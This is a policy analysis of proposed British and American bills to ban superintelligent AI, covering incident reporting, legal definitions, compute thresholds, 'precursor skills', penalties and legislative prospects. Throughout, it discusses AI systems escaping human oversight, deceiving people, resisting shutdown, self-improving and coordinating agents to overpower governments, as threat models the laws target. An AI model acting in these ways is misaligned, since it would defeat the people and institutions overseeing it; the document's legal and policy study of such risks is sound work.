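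Even a threshold of one casualty could still miss slow disempowerment. Rules for the users of AI would do more. For example, a law could require every public body to be able to run its essential services without AI and to practise doing so each year. Such a rule would look like ordinary administrative law, and few people would see it as protection against existential risk.

### Who receives the reports

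| Measure | Recipient | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports within 15 days |
| New York | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| EU | AI Office of the European Commission | Serious incident reports, within 2 to 15 days under the Code |
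| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Commerce Department | Test results before release |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Models and data for testing |

California's Office of Emergency Services coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. Sending AI incident reports there treats the incidents as another kind of disaster for the state to prepare for, whoever or whatever caused them. Illinois sends reports to an agency that handles both emergency management and homeland security, so its law has a slightly stronger security element.

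New York, by contrast, dropped its plan to send reports to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, and the final version of its bill sends them to the financial regulator instead. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* attributes the change to aligning with California. The regulator supervises banks and insurers and is known for enforcing cybersecurity rules strictly. National Law Review expects it to examine AI developers just as closely, with detailed requests for documents. This consumer protection approach may produce better compliance than an emergency office could, but the regulator will need to hire specialists before it can judge a report about an escaped model.

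States usually give a new duty to whichever agency already has suitable staff, so these choices may not mean much. The choice matters more at the federal level. The Commerce Department promotes American business as well as controlling exports, so it has a reason to keep reviews short. A House draft described in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* would also send accident reports to Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Energy Department runs the laboratories that design America's nuclear weapons, and it has scientists with security clearances and buildings suited to secret work. Of these measures, Hawley and Blumenthal's classified tests would come closest to treating AI as a national security matter.

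Secrecy extends beyond the security bodies. California and Illinois both exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised annual totals. California's first summary is due from January 2027.

The state laws do not guarantee that a report reaches anyone responsible for national security. Officials in California and Illinois "may" pass it to the federal government but do not have to. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must warn a suitable authority within 24 hours, but that authority could be the local police. None of the state officials who receive reports can order a developer to suspend a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act would create that power at the federal level.

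Both states have prepared for Congress to take over incident reporting. California lets its emergency office accept compliance with a federal standard at least equivalent to the state's. Illinois also requires the federal standard to include independent audits, so a weaker national rule would not release developers from the state's requirements unless Congress expressly overrode them.

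## How the law can define superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence has to define a machine that nobody has built. A developer could build something equally dangerous that falls outside a narrow definition, while a broad one could put people who write ordinary software at risk of prison. By 4 December 2026, legislators in London and Washington had proposed several definitions, but none was law.

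### The British wording

Section 3 of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a proposed British ban, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the "relevant human authorities", which are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, with helping to write the bill.

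The definition does not mention intelligence. The bill bans a system because of the danger it poses to the state, which fits its supporters' national security argument. A system that could defeat the army would qualify even if it did everything else badly, but one that could only do mathematics would not, even if it outperformed every living mathematician.

The five verbs differ greatly in strength. Neutralising the armed forces is roughly what people imagine a superintelligence doing, but ordinary criminals routinely circumvent the police. The requirement of serious damage to national security excludes petty cases. However, a program that could break into police files and expose every informant might still meet the definition, though few researchers would call it superintelligent. The definition also leaves unclear whether a system must be able to defeat all four authorities or only one.

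Sobel had used a different definition in May. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, his amendment to the cyber bill counted a system as superintelligent if it could "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system would have to be able to do all three, so one that could bring down the British government without disturbing other countries might not meet the definition.

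### The American wording

The oldest of these definitions is in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill of September 2025, which would set up federal testing of advanced models. Under the text published by the U.S. Congress, AI is superintelligent if it has, or could easily be modified to have, all of the following characteristics.

1. It can work autonomously and effectively "for long stretches of time in open-ended environments" in pursuit of broad objectives.
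2. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks".
3. It may be able to change or improve its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control, posing "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

No ban depends on these words, so a vague phrase such as "most domains" does little harm.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September 2026, very probably borrows wording from the earlier bill. Both cover AI that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" certain capabilities, and both use the phrase "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". The summary does not credit Hawley and Blumenthal, and both offices may have copied a third document, but they are unlikely to have chosen the same phrases independently.

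Sanders and Casar dropped the requirements of autonomy and self-modification, and added that a system also counts as superintelligence if it could disempower humanity. They had changed the wording again by 23 September, when they issued the press release that appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

| Version | Comparison with people | Threat to humanity |
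|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal, September 2025 | Matches or exceeds them "across most domains or tasks" | Required as well, through self-modification that could evade control |
| Sanders-Casar, 3 September 2026 | Matches or exceeds them "across a broad range of domains or tasks" | Enough by itself: can disempower humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government |
| Sanders-Casar, 23 September 2026 | Exceeds them "across most domains" | Enough by itself: can "destroy or disempower humanity", including by overthrowing the federal government |

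Most of the September changes narrow the ban. A good chatbot might already match people across a broad range of tasks, and a prosecutor could argue that a program spreading convincing lies about an election undermines the government. The Los Angeles Times describes the bill as covering systems able to "plan and execute" destruction or disempowerment, which would leave out a model that could only write the plan. The press release no longer mentions systems that someone could easily modify. Without those words, a company could release a system that falls just short of the definition and let customers make the remaining changes.

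### Training compute

A legislature can avoid judging what a system can do by counting the calculations that went into training it. For a model that uses all its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on every piece of text, engineers use a simple approximation:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text it learns from, would take about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A developer can calculate this figure before training begins.

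The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill both use a threshold ten times as high, 10^26.

| Model | Estimated training operations | EU line of 10^25 | American line of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) | About 2 × 10^25 | Above, at twice the line | Below, at a fifth of the line |
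| xAI's Grok 4 (2025) | About 5 × 10^26 | Above, at 50 times the line | Above, at five times the line |

These compute estimates come from outside the companies. If OpenAI used less than half as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, GPT-4 would also fall below the European threshold. A regulator would have the developer's own figures, so it would face this uncertainty only if the developer kept poor records or lied.

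Both models passed the European threshold, but neither could overpower a government. Compute is therefore a poor definition of superintelligence, and legislators have used it only to choose which models deserve closer attention. Even for that purpose, a developer can avoid the threshold by using slightly less compute. If the developer of the trillion-parameter model in the example cut the training text by a quarter, training would take 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the American threshold, and the model would probably be only slightly less capable.

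A fixed compute threshold also becomes less useful as methods improve. Suppose, hypothetically, that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two thirds every year. Training a model as capable as Grok 4 would then take about 1.7 × 10^26 operations after one year and 5.6 × 10^25 after two, which is below the American threshold. After four years, the total would be below the European threshold too. Developers can also get better results from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each problem, and training totals don't count that compute.

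Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. A joint resolution must normally pass both houses and be signed by the president, so the definition might change much more slowly than the technology. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new statute, and can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

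### What someone would have to prove

Both bans carry criminal penalties, so prosecutors would have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. The definitions differ in what that proof would require and in how early anyone could tell whether a system is covered.

| Definition | What someone has to show | When they could know |
|---|---|---|
| UK ban, section 3 | The system could seriously damage national security by defeating the authorities | After building and testing it |
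| US ban, comparison with people | It exceeds human performance across most domains | After building and testing it |
| US ban, threat to humanity | It could destroy or disempower humanity | Perhaps never with confidence, unless it tried |
| Hawley-Blumenthal | It has all three characteristics, or easily could | After testing, with some guesswork about modifications |
| Compute threshold | Its training used more than a set number of operations | Before training starts |

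Nobody can conclusively test whether a system meets the British definition, because that would require letting it attack the state. A court would have to rely on simulations and expert opinion, and experts disagree so widely about the risk of extinction that each side could find a distinguished witness to support it.

A comparison with people is easier to test because examiners can set humans and machines the same tasks. But someone has to choose the tasks and the people. A model that outperformed the average adult at 80 tasks out of 100, and the best specialist at 20, would exceed human performance across most domains by the first standard but not the second. The sponsors do not specify in their summaries which people they mean.

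### Four hard cases

The table shows how each definition of superintelligence, and the American compute threshold, applies to systems that do not fit the usual picture of a single rebellious machine.

| Case | UK ban, section 3 | US ban | Hawley-Blumenthal | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model that can only hack | Yes, if it could cripple the authorities | Probably not | No | Only if its training was large enough |
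| A thousand coordinated agents, none dangerous alone | Probably | Possibly | Possibly | No, if each model is below the line |
| A dangerous system that obeys its owner | Yes | Yes | Only if it might also escape control | Depends only on its training |
| A system whose danger appears after training | Yes, but late | Yes, but late | Yes, but late | Line applies early, whatever the danger |

A model that could enter any military network in Britain but do nothing else would meet the British definition, which does not require breadth. It would not meet either of the American definitions that compare AI with people. Sanders and Casar's ban could cover it only if crippling networks were enough to overthrow the government. Their proposed agency would instead supervise the removal of capabilities such as unauthorised cyberattacks. The British definition handles this case best, because losing command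 of its armed forces would harm a country just as much if the model could do nothing else.

About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which makes coordinated agents a practical problem. If a company trained one model with 5 × 10^25 operations and ran a thousand copies, the training total would still be 5 × 10^25, because the copies share their training. If it trained a thousand different models with 5 × 10^24 operations each, the total would be 5 × 10^27, or 50 times the American threshold, but a threshold applied to each model separately would not cover any of them.

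Definitions based on ability can cover a group of AI agents if judges accept that the group forms one system. The British draft defines an AI system by its capacity to adapt in ways its developers did not fully specify, and does not limit the term to one model. Hawley and Blumenthal define an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool", but they define superintelligence as a kind of "artificial intelligence", which they describe more broadly as technology. A group of agents might therefore count as superintelligence even if no model in it was an "advanced" system whose developer had to join the testing programme. If the agents belonged to ten companies and began cooperating online, a prosecutor would struggle to find anyone who had developed the whole group.

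The British ban covers even obedient systems, because section 3 depends on what a system can do, whatever its owner wants. It therefore addresses a danger that the phrase "loss of control" leaves out. A general with an obedient system that could defeat the police and the rest of the army could seize power without losing control of the system. Hawley and Blumenthal's third characteristic and Sobel's amendment, however, both require a potential to evade human control. That requirement makes sense in a law about runaway systems, but it leaves a large gap in a law about national security.

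The last case is the most serious for a ban. Researchers often discover what a model can do only by testing it after training, and by then a superintelligence might have copied itself elsewhere. A law that bans only the finished system could therefore take effect too late, even if it defines the offence accurately.

### Precursors

ControlAI tries to solve this with a draft that also regulates three kinds of precursor. The home secretary would list these precursors in regulations, and the draft sets the first entries.

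Precursor resources are measurable inputs that are essential to a process contributing to superintelligence. The home secretary must list compute as one of them. The draft defines compute as the capacity of chips and systems designed mainly to speed up AI work, so it measures available hardware rather than training operations, and it gives no figure. Suppliers designated by the home secretary would have to record who receives the resource, how much they get and, as far as the supplier knows, why they want it. Officials could then notice a very large project before it produced a model.

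Precursor skills are abilities of an AI system that suggest it is getting closer to superintelligence. There are four on the initial list:

- gaining unauthorised access to computer systems
- persuading, manipulating or deceiving people into seriously harmful acts
- obtaining enough money, credit or income to buy infrastructure, services or staff
- designing, making or procuring dangerous technology, such as biological weapons.

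A system has a precursor skill only if it can use that skill "independently". A model that is told to break into a bank's computer systems and works out the steps itself meets this test, even if a person types the commands it produces, but a model that follows a hacker's step-by-step instructions does not.

Precursor accelerants are research aims that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or easier to build. The home secretary must list automated AI research and development as one, meaning research in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. The rule applies when a system decides or materially influences the aims or methods of the research and no person has approved them before each important stage. An engineer could still ask a model to write code for an experiment she had designed. A laboratory that let a model choose and run its own experiments all weekend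 would probably break the rule.

The precursors change what a prosecutor has to prove. Under the draft, work designed to produce a material improvement in one of the four skills counts as facilitating the development of superintelligence. If the charge is recklessness, the law would presume a substantial risk if the person's work had led to such an improvement. A court could therefore convict a developer without deciding whether any machine could defeat the army, and most trials would probably focus on the precursors instead of section 3.

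This gives the authorities an earlier warning, but only if danger grows gradually. If a model gained several dangerous abilities in a single training run, tests on the previous model would have shown little sign of them. The drafters address part of this problem by requiring precautions against "transferable gains", where training in one ability improves another. For example, a model that learned to write better software might also become better at hacking.

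Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the American bill would also prohibit systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. ControlAI's draft addresses the same process but would forbid research that aims at it, so a British laboratory could break the law even if its attempt failed. The American wording, as Roll Call describes it, forbids systems that have the ability.

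### Too vague or too broad

American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know in advance what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law about crimes that posed a serious potential risk of injury, because judges could not tell how to measure the risk or how much of it was enough. A defendant could make the same argument against a law that defines superintelligence by a system's capacity to disempower humanity. The comparison is imperfect, because judges applying the sentencing law had to imagine a typical crime, while a jury in a superintelligence trial could hear evidence about a real system.

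British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, though they can declare it incompatible with human rights. They also accept criminal offences that leave a good deal to judgement. In 2004 the Court of Appeal upheld the manslaughter convictions of two doctors, Amit Misra and Rajeev Srivastava, who had argued that the offence was too uncertain because juries had to decide how bad the negligence was. A jury applying section 3 would have a harder judgement to make, because no juror has seen a superintelligence, whereas most have some idea of what a careful doctor does.

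Under section 13 of the draft, an improvement in a skill is "material" if someone with relevant expertise would consider it a meaningful increase on the evidence reasonably available at the time. Ministers may also set tests and thresholds that count as evidence but are not conclusive. These would help developers considerably once they existed, but the Act would take effect three months after royal assent, and the draft sets no deadline for publishing them.

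The stronger objection is that the precursor skills are too broad. Suppose a British security company trains a model to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, so that the clients can repair the weaknesses it finds. The same model could enter networks without permission, so improving it would materially improve a precursor skill. The draft expressly bars the company from defending itself by pointing to the benefits. The developer of an adaptive trading program might have a similar problem if the program could earn enough, without supervision, to rent computers or hire staff.

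ControlAI's draft contains several safeguards against overreach, which would help these two only in part.

- Before making rules on precautions, the home secretary must give Parliament an assessment explaining the threats they address and why they go no further than necessary, and must review it at least every six months.
- The burden of the precautions must be proportionate to the risk that someone's work will materially improve a skill. This applies to the precautions, not to the offence of deliberately improving a skill.
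- Individuals have a defence if they did not intend to do anything that might amount to or contribute to an offence, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A scientist who stumbled on a dangerous ability could use this, but an engineer who set out to build a better hacking tool could not.
- The definition of manipulation excludes persuading people to express opinions or do other things that human rights law protects as free expression.

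Parliament could help the security company by adding a licence for defensive research. The licence would weaken the ban somewhat, since a model that is good at defending networks is also good at attacking them, but without it Britain could make its own networks harder to protect.

The sponsors of the American ban also say it is narrower than it sounds. Casar told Roll Call that it would not pause all AI systems, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* notes that it would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. A ban on systems that can deceive humans would still need careful limits, because it could otherwise cover a program that bluffs at poker. The sponsors' accounts also differ on systems that can resist being switched off. A statement from Sanders's office in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* includes them among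 the systems the Act would outlaw, but under the summary of 3 September, the new agency would supervise the removal of that ability. It is therefore unclear whether a developer would have to repair such a model or destroy it.

Trump adds to the confusion by calling all AI "super intelligence", a term he wants used in American government documents. Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* points out that readers of an official report on the risks of "super intelligence" might not know whether it concerned ChatGPT or a hypothetical machine smarter than any human. The ambiguity should trouble voters more than judges, because a court applies the definition in the statute, whatever officials call the technology elsewhere.

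Ministers could extend the lists of precursors, so a British developer would also have to watch for changes in the law. Both Houses would have to approve any new skill, while a new resource would take effect unless either House objected. The drafters seem to have wanted both Houses to approve new accelerants too, but a numbering error in section 6 makes the approval rule refer to itself instead of to the power to add accelerants. A court would probably see what the drafters meant, and Parliament could correct the error in committee if the bill got that far.

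## Bills to prohibit superintelligence

Alex Sobel's bill in the UK and the Sanders-Casar bill in the US would both make it a crime to build superintelligence. In practice, they would mostly affect work well short of that, because a law that applied only once superintelligence existed would come too late. The British bill would punish people for making AI systems more dangerous, and the American bill would also forbid them to keep a dangerous system they already have.

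### The offences in the British bill

ControlAI had a complete draft of Sobel's bill by May 2026. It published the proposed law on 7 September, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), and Sobel introduced the bill the next day. The introduced bill's definition of superintelligence, as quoted by Mondaq, differs from the May draft's only in using "capability" instead of "capabilities", which makes no legal difference. The main aims are the same, but smaller provisions may have changed over the summer.

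Under ControlAI's draft, a person commits the main offence by intentionally doing work designed to develop a superintelligence or help someone else develop one. A person also commits it through recklessness if there was a substantial risk that their work could lead to superintelligence, and they either failed to consider that risk properly or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have stopped.

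The bill would make both parts of that test easier to prove. A court would presume a substantial risk if the work had materially improved a precursor skill, such as hacking. The home secretary would have to prescribe precautions for AI developers, including filtering dangerous material out of training data and ensuring that training does not reward dangerous behaviour. Breaking those rules in a way connected with the risk would be enough to prove recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary. Following a voluntary industry code would not be a defence to the intentional offence.

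The draft makes it a separate offence to intentionally pursue automated AI research, with the same penalties as for building superintelligence. This provision would probably affect leading laboratories soonest, since it applies without evidence that any system has become dangerous.

### Penalties and inspections

An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Parliament used the same formula for fines in the Online Safety Act 2023. If the offence continued, the court could add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover. It would also have to order the company to forfeit relevant model weights, code, data and hardware, and would normally order their destruction.

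The draft lets inspectors enter business premises at a reasonable time without a warrant. They need no suspicion of a crime if the business already has monitoring duties under the bill. Inspectors could run their own tests on an AI system and forbid the company to watch or to keep the detailed results. This secrecy is sensible, because a developer that knew the questions could train its next model to pass, but it would also make a mistaken result hard to challenge. Anyone who obstructed an inspector could go to prison for up to two years.

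Ministers could order a company to suspend work if they reasonably believed the work was breaking the law and adding to the risk of superintelligence. They could also issue emergency directions to companies that had not broken any rule.

The draft would give all these powers to the home secretary, who is responsible for the police and MI5. This choice of minister fits Sobel's argument that the government should treat superintelligence as "a national security priority". But AI policy and the AI Security Institute (AISI) belong to the technology department, so the draft would separate the legal powers from most of the government's technical experts. It partly solves this by letting the home secretary delegate enforcement to another public authority.

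### A coding model that learns to hack

Suppose a company in Cambridge with a turnover of £50 million trains a model to write and repair software. Its previous model could break into 4 of 50 practice networks without help. The new one can break into 30 of them, although nobody trained it to hack.

The company has probably not committed the intentional offence, because it designed the training to improve coding. A prosecutor would have to rely on recklessness. Any expert would call a rise from 4 networks to 30 a meaningful increase, so the law would presume a substantial risk. It is unclear whether the company could rebut that presumption, because the draft expressly allows contrary evidence when a developer has broken the precautions but does not mention it here.

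The case would then depend on how carefully the company had behaved. The precautions must cover skills that improve one another, as programming and hacking do because they draw on much of the same knowledge, so the company could hardly claim that it had no warning. It would have a good defence if it had tested for hacking every week and stopped as soon as the scores rose, but a poor one if it ran its first hacking test after training had finished. Keeping the model on a sealed network would help less than the company might expect, because the draft tells the court to consider extra precautions that prevent the development of superintelligence, but not those that only manage the danger afterwards.

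If the company carried on training after the test, it would commit a new offence each day and could no longer claim to be surprised. If it stopped and told the government, it might benefit from a self-reporting scheme, meant to prevent fear of prosecution from deterring people from reporting accidents. However, the scheme would protect only those who could show that they had taken the prescribed measures. Under the draft, the offences also apply three months after royal assent, but ministers have six months to create the scheme, so it might not yet exist for a company that made its discovery in the fourth month.

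Employees could be guilty too, because anyone who takes part in a company's offence is treated as having committed it. There is a defence for people who did not know what they were contributing to and took all reasonable steps. It would probably cover an engineer who had only corrected formatting in the training data, but probably not a manager who had read a warning about hacking and postponed the tests.

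If convicted, the company could be fined £18 million, more than a third of its annual turnover. That figure would apply because it is higher than 10% of turnover, which would be £5 million. Further fines could add about £6,850 a day. The company might keep the model, because the forfeiture clause covers items used in or produced by the development of a superintelligence, and its lawyers could point out that no superintelligence had existed.

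The company would also not automatically commit an offence by selling the model. The draft forbids deploying a superintelligence, but not a model that merely has a precursor skill. To stop the sale, the home secretary would have to issue a suspension notice or an emergency direction. This is odd, because the sale endangers the public more than the training does.

A prosecutor could choose the lesser offence of breaching the precautions, which carries only a fine. (The clause that sets the fine cites the wrong subsection, which Parliament would need to correct.) The lesser charge seems fairer for a company that tested too late but meant no harm. But the draft does not require a prosecutor to choose it, and the possibility of a life sentence would affect how people worked long before any trial.

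### Could government scientists break the law?

An Act of Parliament normally binds the government only if it does so expressly or by clear implication. ControlAI's draft expressly binds the government to the main offences and the rules on precursors, and contains no exemption for research, defence or intelligence. This fits its purpose, because a superintelligence built by the Ministry of Defence could escape as easily as one built by a company.

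AISI could test models' hacking skills without much legal risk, since measuring a skill does not improve it. But evaluators often give a model extra tools or a little more training to find out the most a criminal could do with it. If the extra training is designed to make the model better at hacking, it appears to meet the definition of facilitating superintelligence, even though the evaluators only want to warn people. They could not defend themselves by arguing that their work was beneficial or secondary to other research.

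A defence scientist would be in a worse position, because training an AI system to break into an enemy's air-defence network without supervision, or to design drones on its own, would be deliberately improving a precursor skill. Britain would have to give up this work while Russia and China continued it. Legislators could reasonably accept that disadvantage for systems approaching superintelligence, but the draft covers any material improvement, however far the system is from being able to overpower a government.

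No sensible prosecutor would charge AISI's staff for doing their jobs, but scientists who could face life in prison might want a firmer assurance. Parliament could provide one by exempting named evaluators, who would work under a licence and keep the models they alter in secure buildings. An exemption for the armed forces would be harder to justify, because it would let the state build what it forbids everyone else to build.

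The part of the draft on inspections, penalties and suspension notices does not say that it binds the Crown (the legal term for the government). A court might decide that Parliament had implied this, but the Ministry of Defence could argue that it had to obey the ban but did not have to admit inspectors.

### The duty to seek a treaty

The British bill would require the home secretary to "seek to secure" a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence. Under ControlAI's draft, the agreement should include inspections and ways to persuade other countries to join. The home secretary would have to arrange at least one ministerial meeting every six months and report to Parliament each year. A court could probably rule against a home secretary who never tried to secure the prohibition, but nobody could sue the government on the grounds that China had refused to join.

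The draft requires the home secretary to hold talks with the Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and with other governments he or she considers appropriate. It doesn't name China, so a home secretary could meet the duty for years by talking only to allies, even though a ban could not work without China.

Sobel wants Britain to use its 2027 G20 presidency for the talks, and argues that delaying them increases the danger of losing control of AI. Prime Minister Burnham plans an AI agreement for the G20 summit, but his four aims do not include a prohibition.

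### The American ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently forbid anyone in the United States to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the sponsors define advanced AI as any system trained with 10^25 or more operations. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, probably used about twice that amount, so the pause would prevent companies from training new models even of that size.

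The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call reports that companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. An advisory board of scientists would help the department write the rules.

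The bill's provisions on "superintelligence precursor characteristics" are the part most likely to affect existing products. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six of these traits and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one. They include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development and the ability to bypass restrictions to hack into computers.

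If the Cambridge company were in California, it might therefore be breaking the law by keeping its new model, and its investors might be too if they kept funding the work. Criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, so the company could face prosecution if it did nothing after seeing the test results. The department would supervise the removal of abilities such as unauthorised hacking, which suggests that the company could repair the model rather than destroy it.

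An individual could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as a legal action that forces the company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently bars it from doing business. In their summary, Sanders and Casar compare the prison term to the penalties for building nuclear weapons, though Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, attributes the comparison to press coverage. American law is harsher on nuclear weapons, with a minimum sentence of 25 years for making an atomic weapon without authority.

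| | UK bill, in ControlAI's draft | US bill |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Nobody may develop, deploy or operate it | Nobody may develop or deploy it |
| Work that falls short of it | Crime to improve a precursor skill deliberately or recklessly, or to automate AI research | Pause on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more |
| An existing model that can hack | Legal to keep unless ministers intervene | Illegal to possess, fund or deploy |
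| Longest prison sentence | Life | 20 years |
| Heaviest penalty for a company | £18 million or 10% of turnover, plus daily fines and forfeiture | Dissolution |
| Enforced by | Home secretary | New Department of AI |
| International duty | Seek a worldwide ban | Pursue agreements, work with allies and use export controls |

### What happened at Westminster

Sobel introduced his bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech proposing a new law. Three days later, on 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking him to support it. Stan reports that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The signatories came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, among others, and ranged from John McDonnell on the Labour left to the former Conservative minister Zac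 Goldsmith. They asked for a domestic ban and "a coalition of the willing".

The signatures of Butler and the former ministers make the letter harder to dismiss as the work of people who have never run a department. But the signatories were a small minority of Parliament, and campaigners need support from ministers more than they need additional signatures.

The government had already rejected the bill as the wrong approach and was exploring narrower measures on national security. Its usual explanation, which a minister gave peers in November 2025, is that Britain already regulates AI through a range of existing rules. Those rules can punish someone who uses AI to hack a bank, but they do not forbid training a model that could overpower a government. The explanation is therefore a reason to avoid a general AI law, but it has little bearing on whether Parliament should ban superintelligence.

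The bill was due for second reading, the first full debate on its principles, on Friday 13 November. MPs appear not to have debated or voted on it. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* described a debate six days later as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber, which suggests that MPs had not debated Sobel's bill.

This would be a common fate for such a bill. On the Fridays set aside for private members' bills, the first few bills usually take up all the time. At the end of the sitting a clerk reads out the titles of the rest, and one MP can block a bill by calling "object". Parallel Parliament's *Presentation Bills (PMBs) currently before Parliament* calls second reading the most difficult hurdle for private members' bills, whereas every government bill since 1986 has passed it. Presentation bills are a similar type that MPs introduce without a speech.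 In early 2026 the page listed 136 of them as still in their initial stages, one in committee after passing second reading, and at least one more awaiting third reading.

Sobel can ask for another Friday, but his bill will lapse if it has not passed by the end of the parliamentary session, probably in 2027. In the autumn, Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described the bill as unlikely to progress much further, but arguably the most significant legislative move on AI safety in Britain so far. Both judgements seem right. The bill has made ministers explain their position, and it gives a future government a text to start from.

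### What happened in Congress

The American bill's supporters include researchers at the companies it would restrict. The Los Angeles Times quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI, who thought superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and objected to "playing such games" with it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present path. Their statements are good evidence that some insiders are alarmed, though they speak for themselves, not for their employers.

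Some people who share the sponsors' fears have withheld their support. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but that "a more measured approach is necessary".

Both versions of the bill, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee in November. They will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce them with new numbers. The Democratic victory in the midterms improves the bill's chances of a hearing. Landes reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded to the victory by calling for a pause, a new regulator and a permanent ban. Voters also passed about 33 local measures restricting data centres, but mainly because of electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so the election was not a vote for the ban.

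The Democrats will have 56 senators, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, the Senate's delaying procedure. So at least four Republicans would have to support the ban, and more if any Democrats opposed it. President Trump could then veto it.

Casar seems to have drawn the same conclusion. According to Reason, he told the podcast *Machine Gods* in November that he wanted a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (RSI) and thought some Republicans might support it. He had posted "Ban RSI" the day after METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research.

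Even a short bill would need to define "recursive self-improvement", a term the present bill uses once and never defines. Casar could borrow the test in the British draft, which is whether a person approved the aims and methods of the research before each important stage. That is easier to apply than a test of whether AI has "greatly" accelerated the work, because a laboratory can keep records of who approved what.

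### Can anyone enforce a ban?

Criminal law normally deters people by punishing some of those who break it. This works badly if a single violation could destroy the government responsible for punishing it. The heavy sentences would therefore matter mainly because they could influence people still deciding what to build, and the inspections would matter more than the sentences.

The British ban would not apply to work carried out wholly abroad, and most leading developers are American. It could affect Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Under ControlAI's draft, work counts as British if a substantial part of its technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place in the country, so a company that rented chips in Texas might still be covered. The company might avoid the law by moving its researchers there too, but Britain would then lose the jobs and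 any chance to inspect the work, without making the world safer.

The United States has more power over the industry because most of the leading companies are there. Officials could find a very large training project by its use of chips and electricity, at least while such projects need so much of both. Dissolution is a less convincing threat, because hospitals, banks and government offices depend on Google and Microsoft for ordinary computing, and a prosecutor might hesitate to close either company over the conduct of one research team. A court-ordered sale of the AI division, or the loss of its federal charter, would be a smaller penalty that the government might use.

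Opponents also say that China would continue developing advanced AI, and Casar acknowledged that some in the industry object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry sets safety rules according to its own tolerance for risk. MeriTalk reports that Sanders's office made a related argument: the big AI companies had said they would halt or pause if their technology became hard to operate safely, but were racing ahead. Both are good arguments for compulsory rules over voluntary ones, but neither answers the objection about China.

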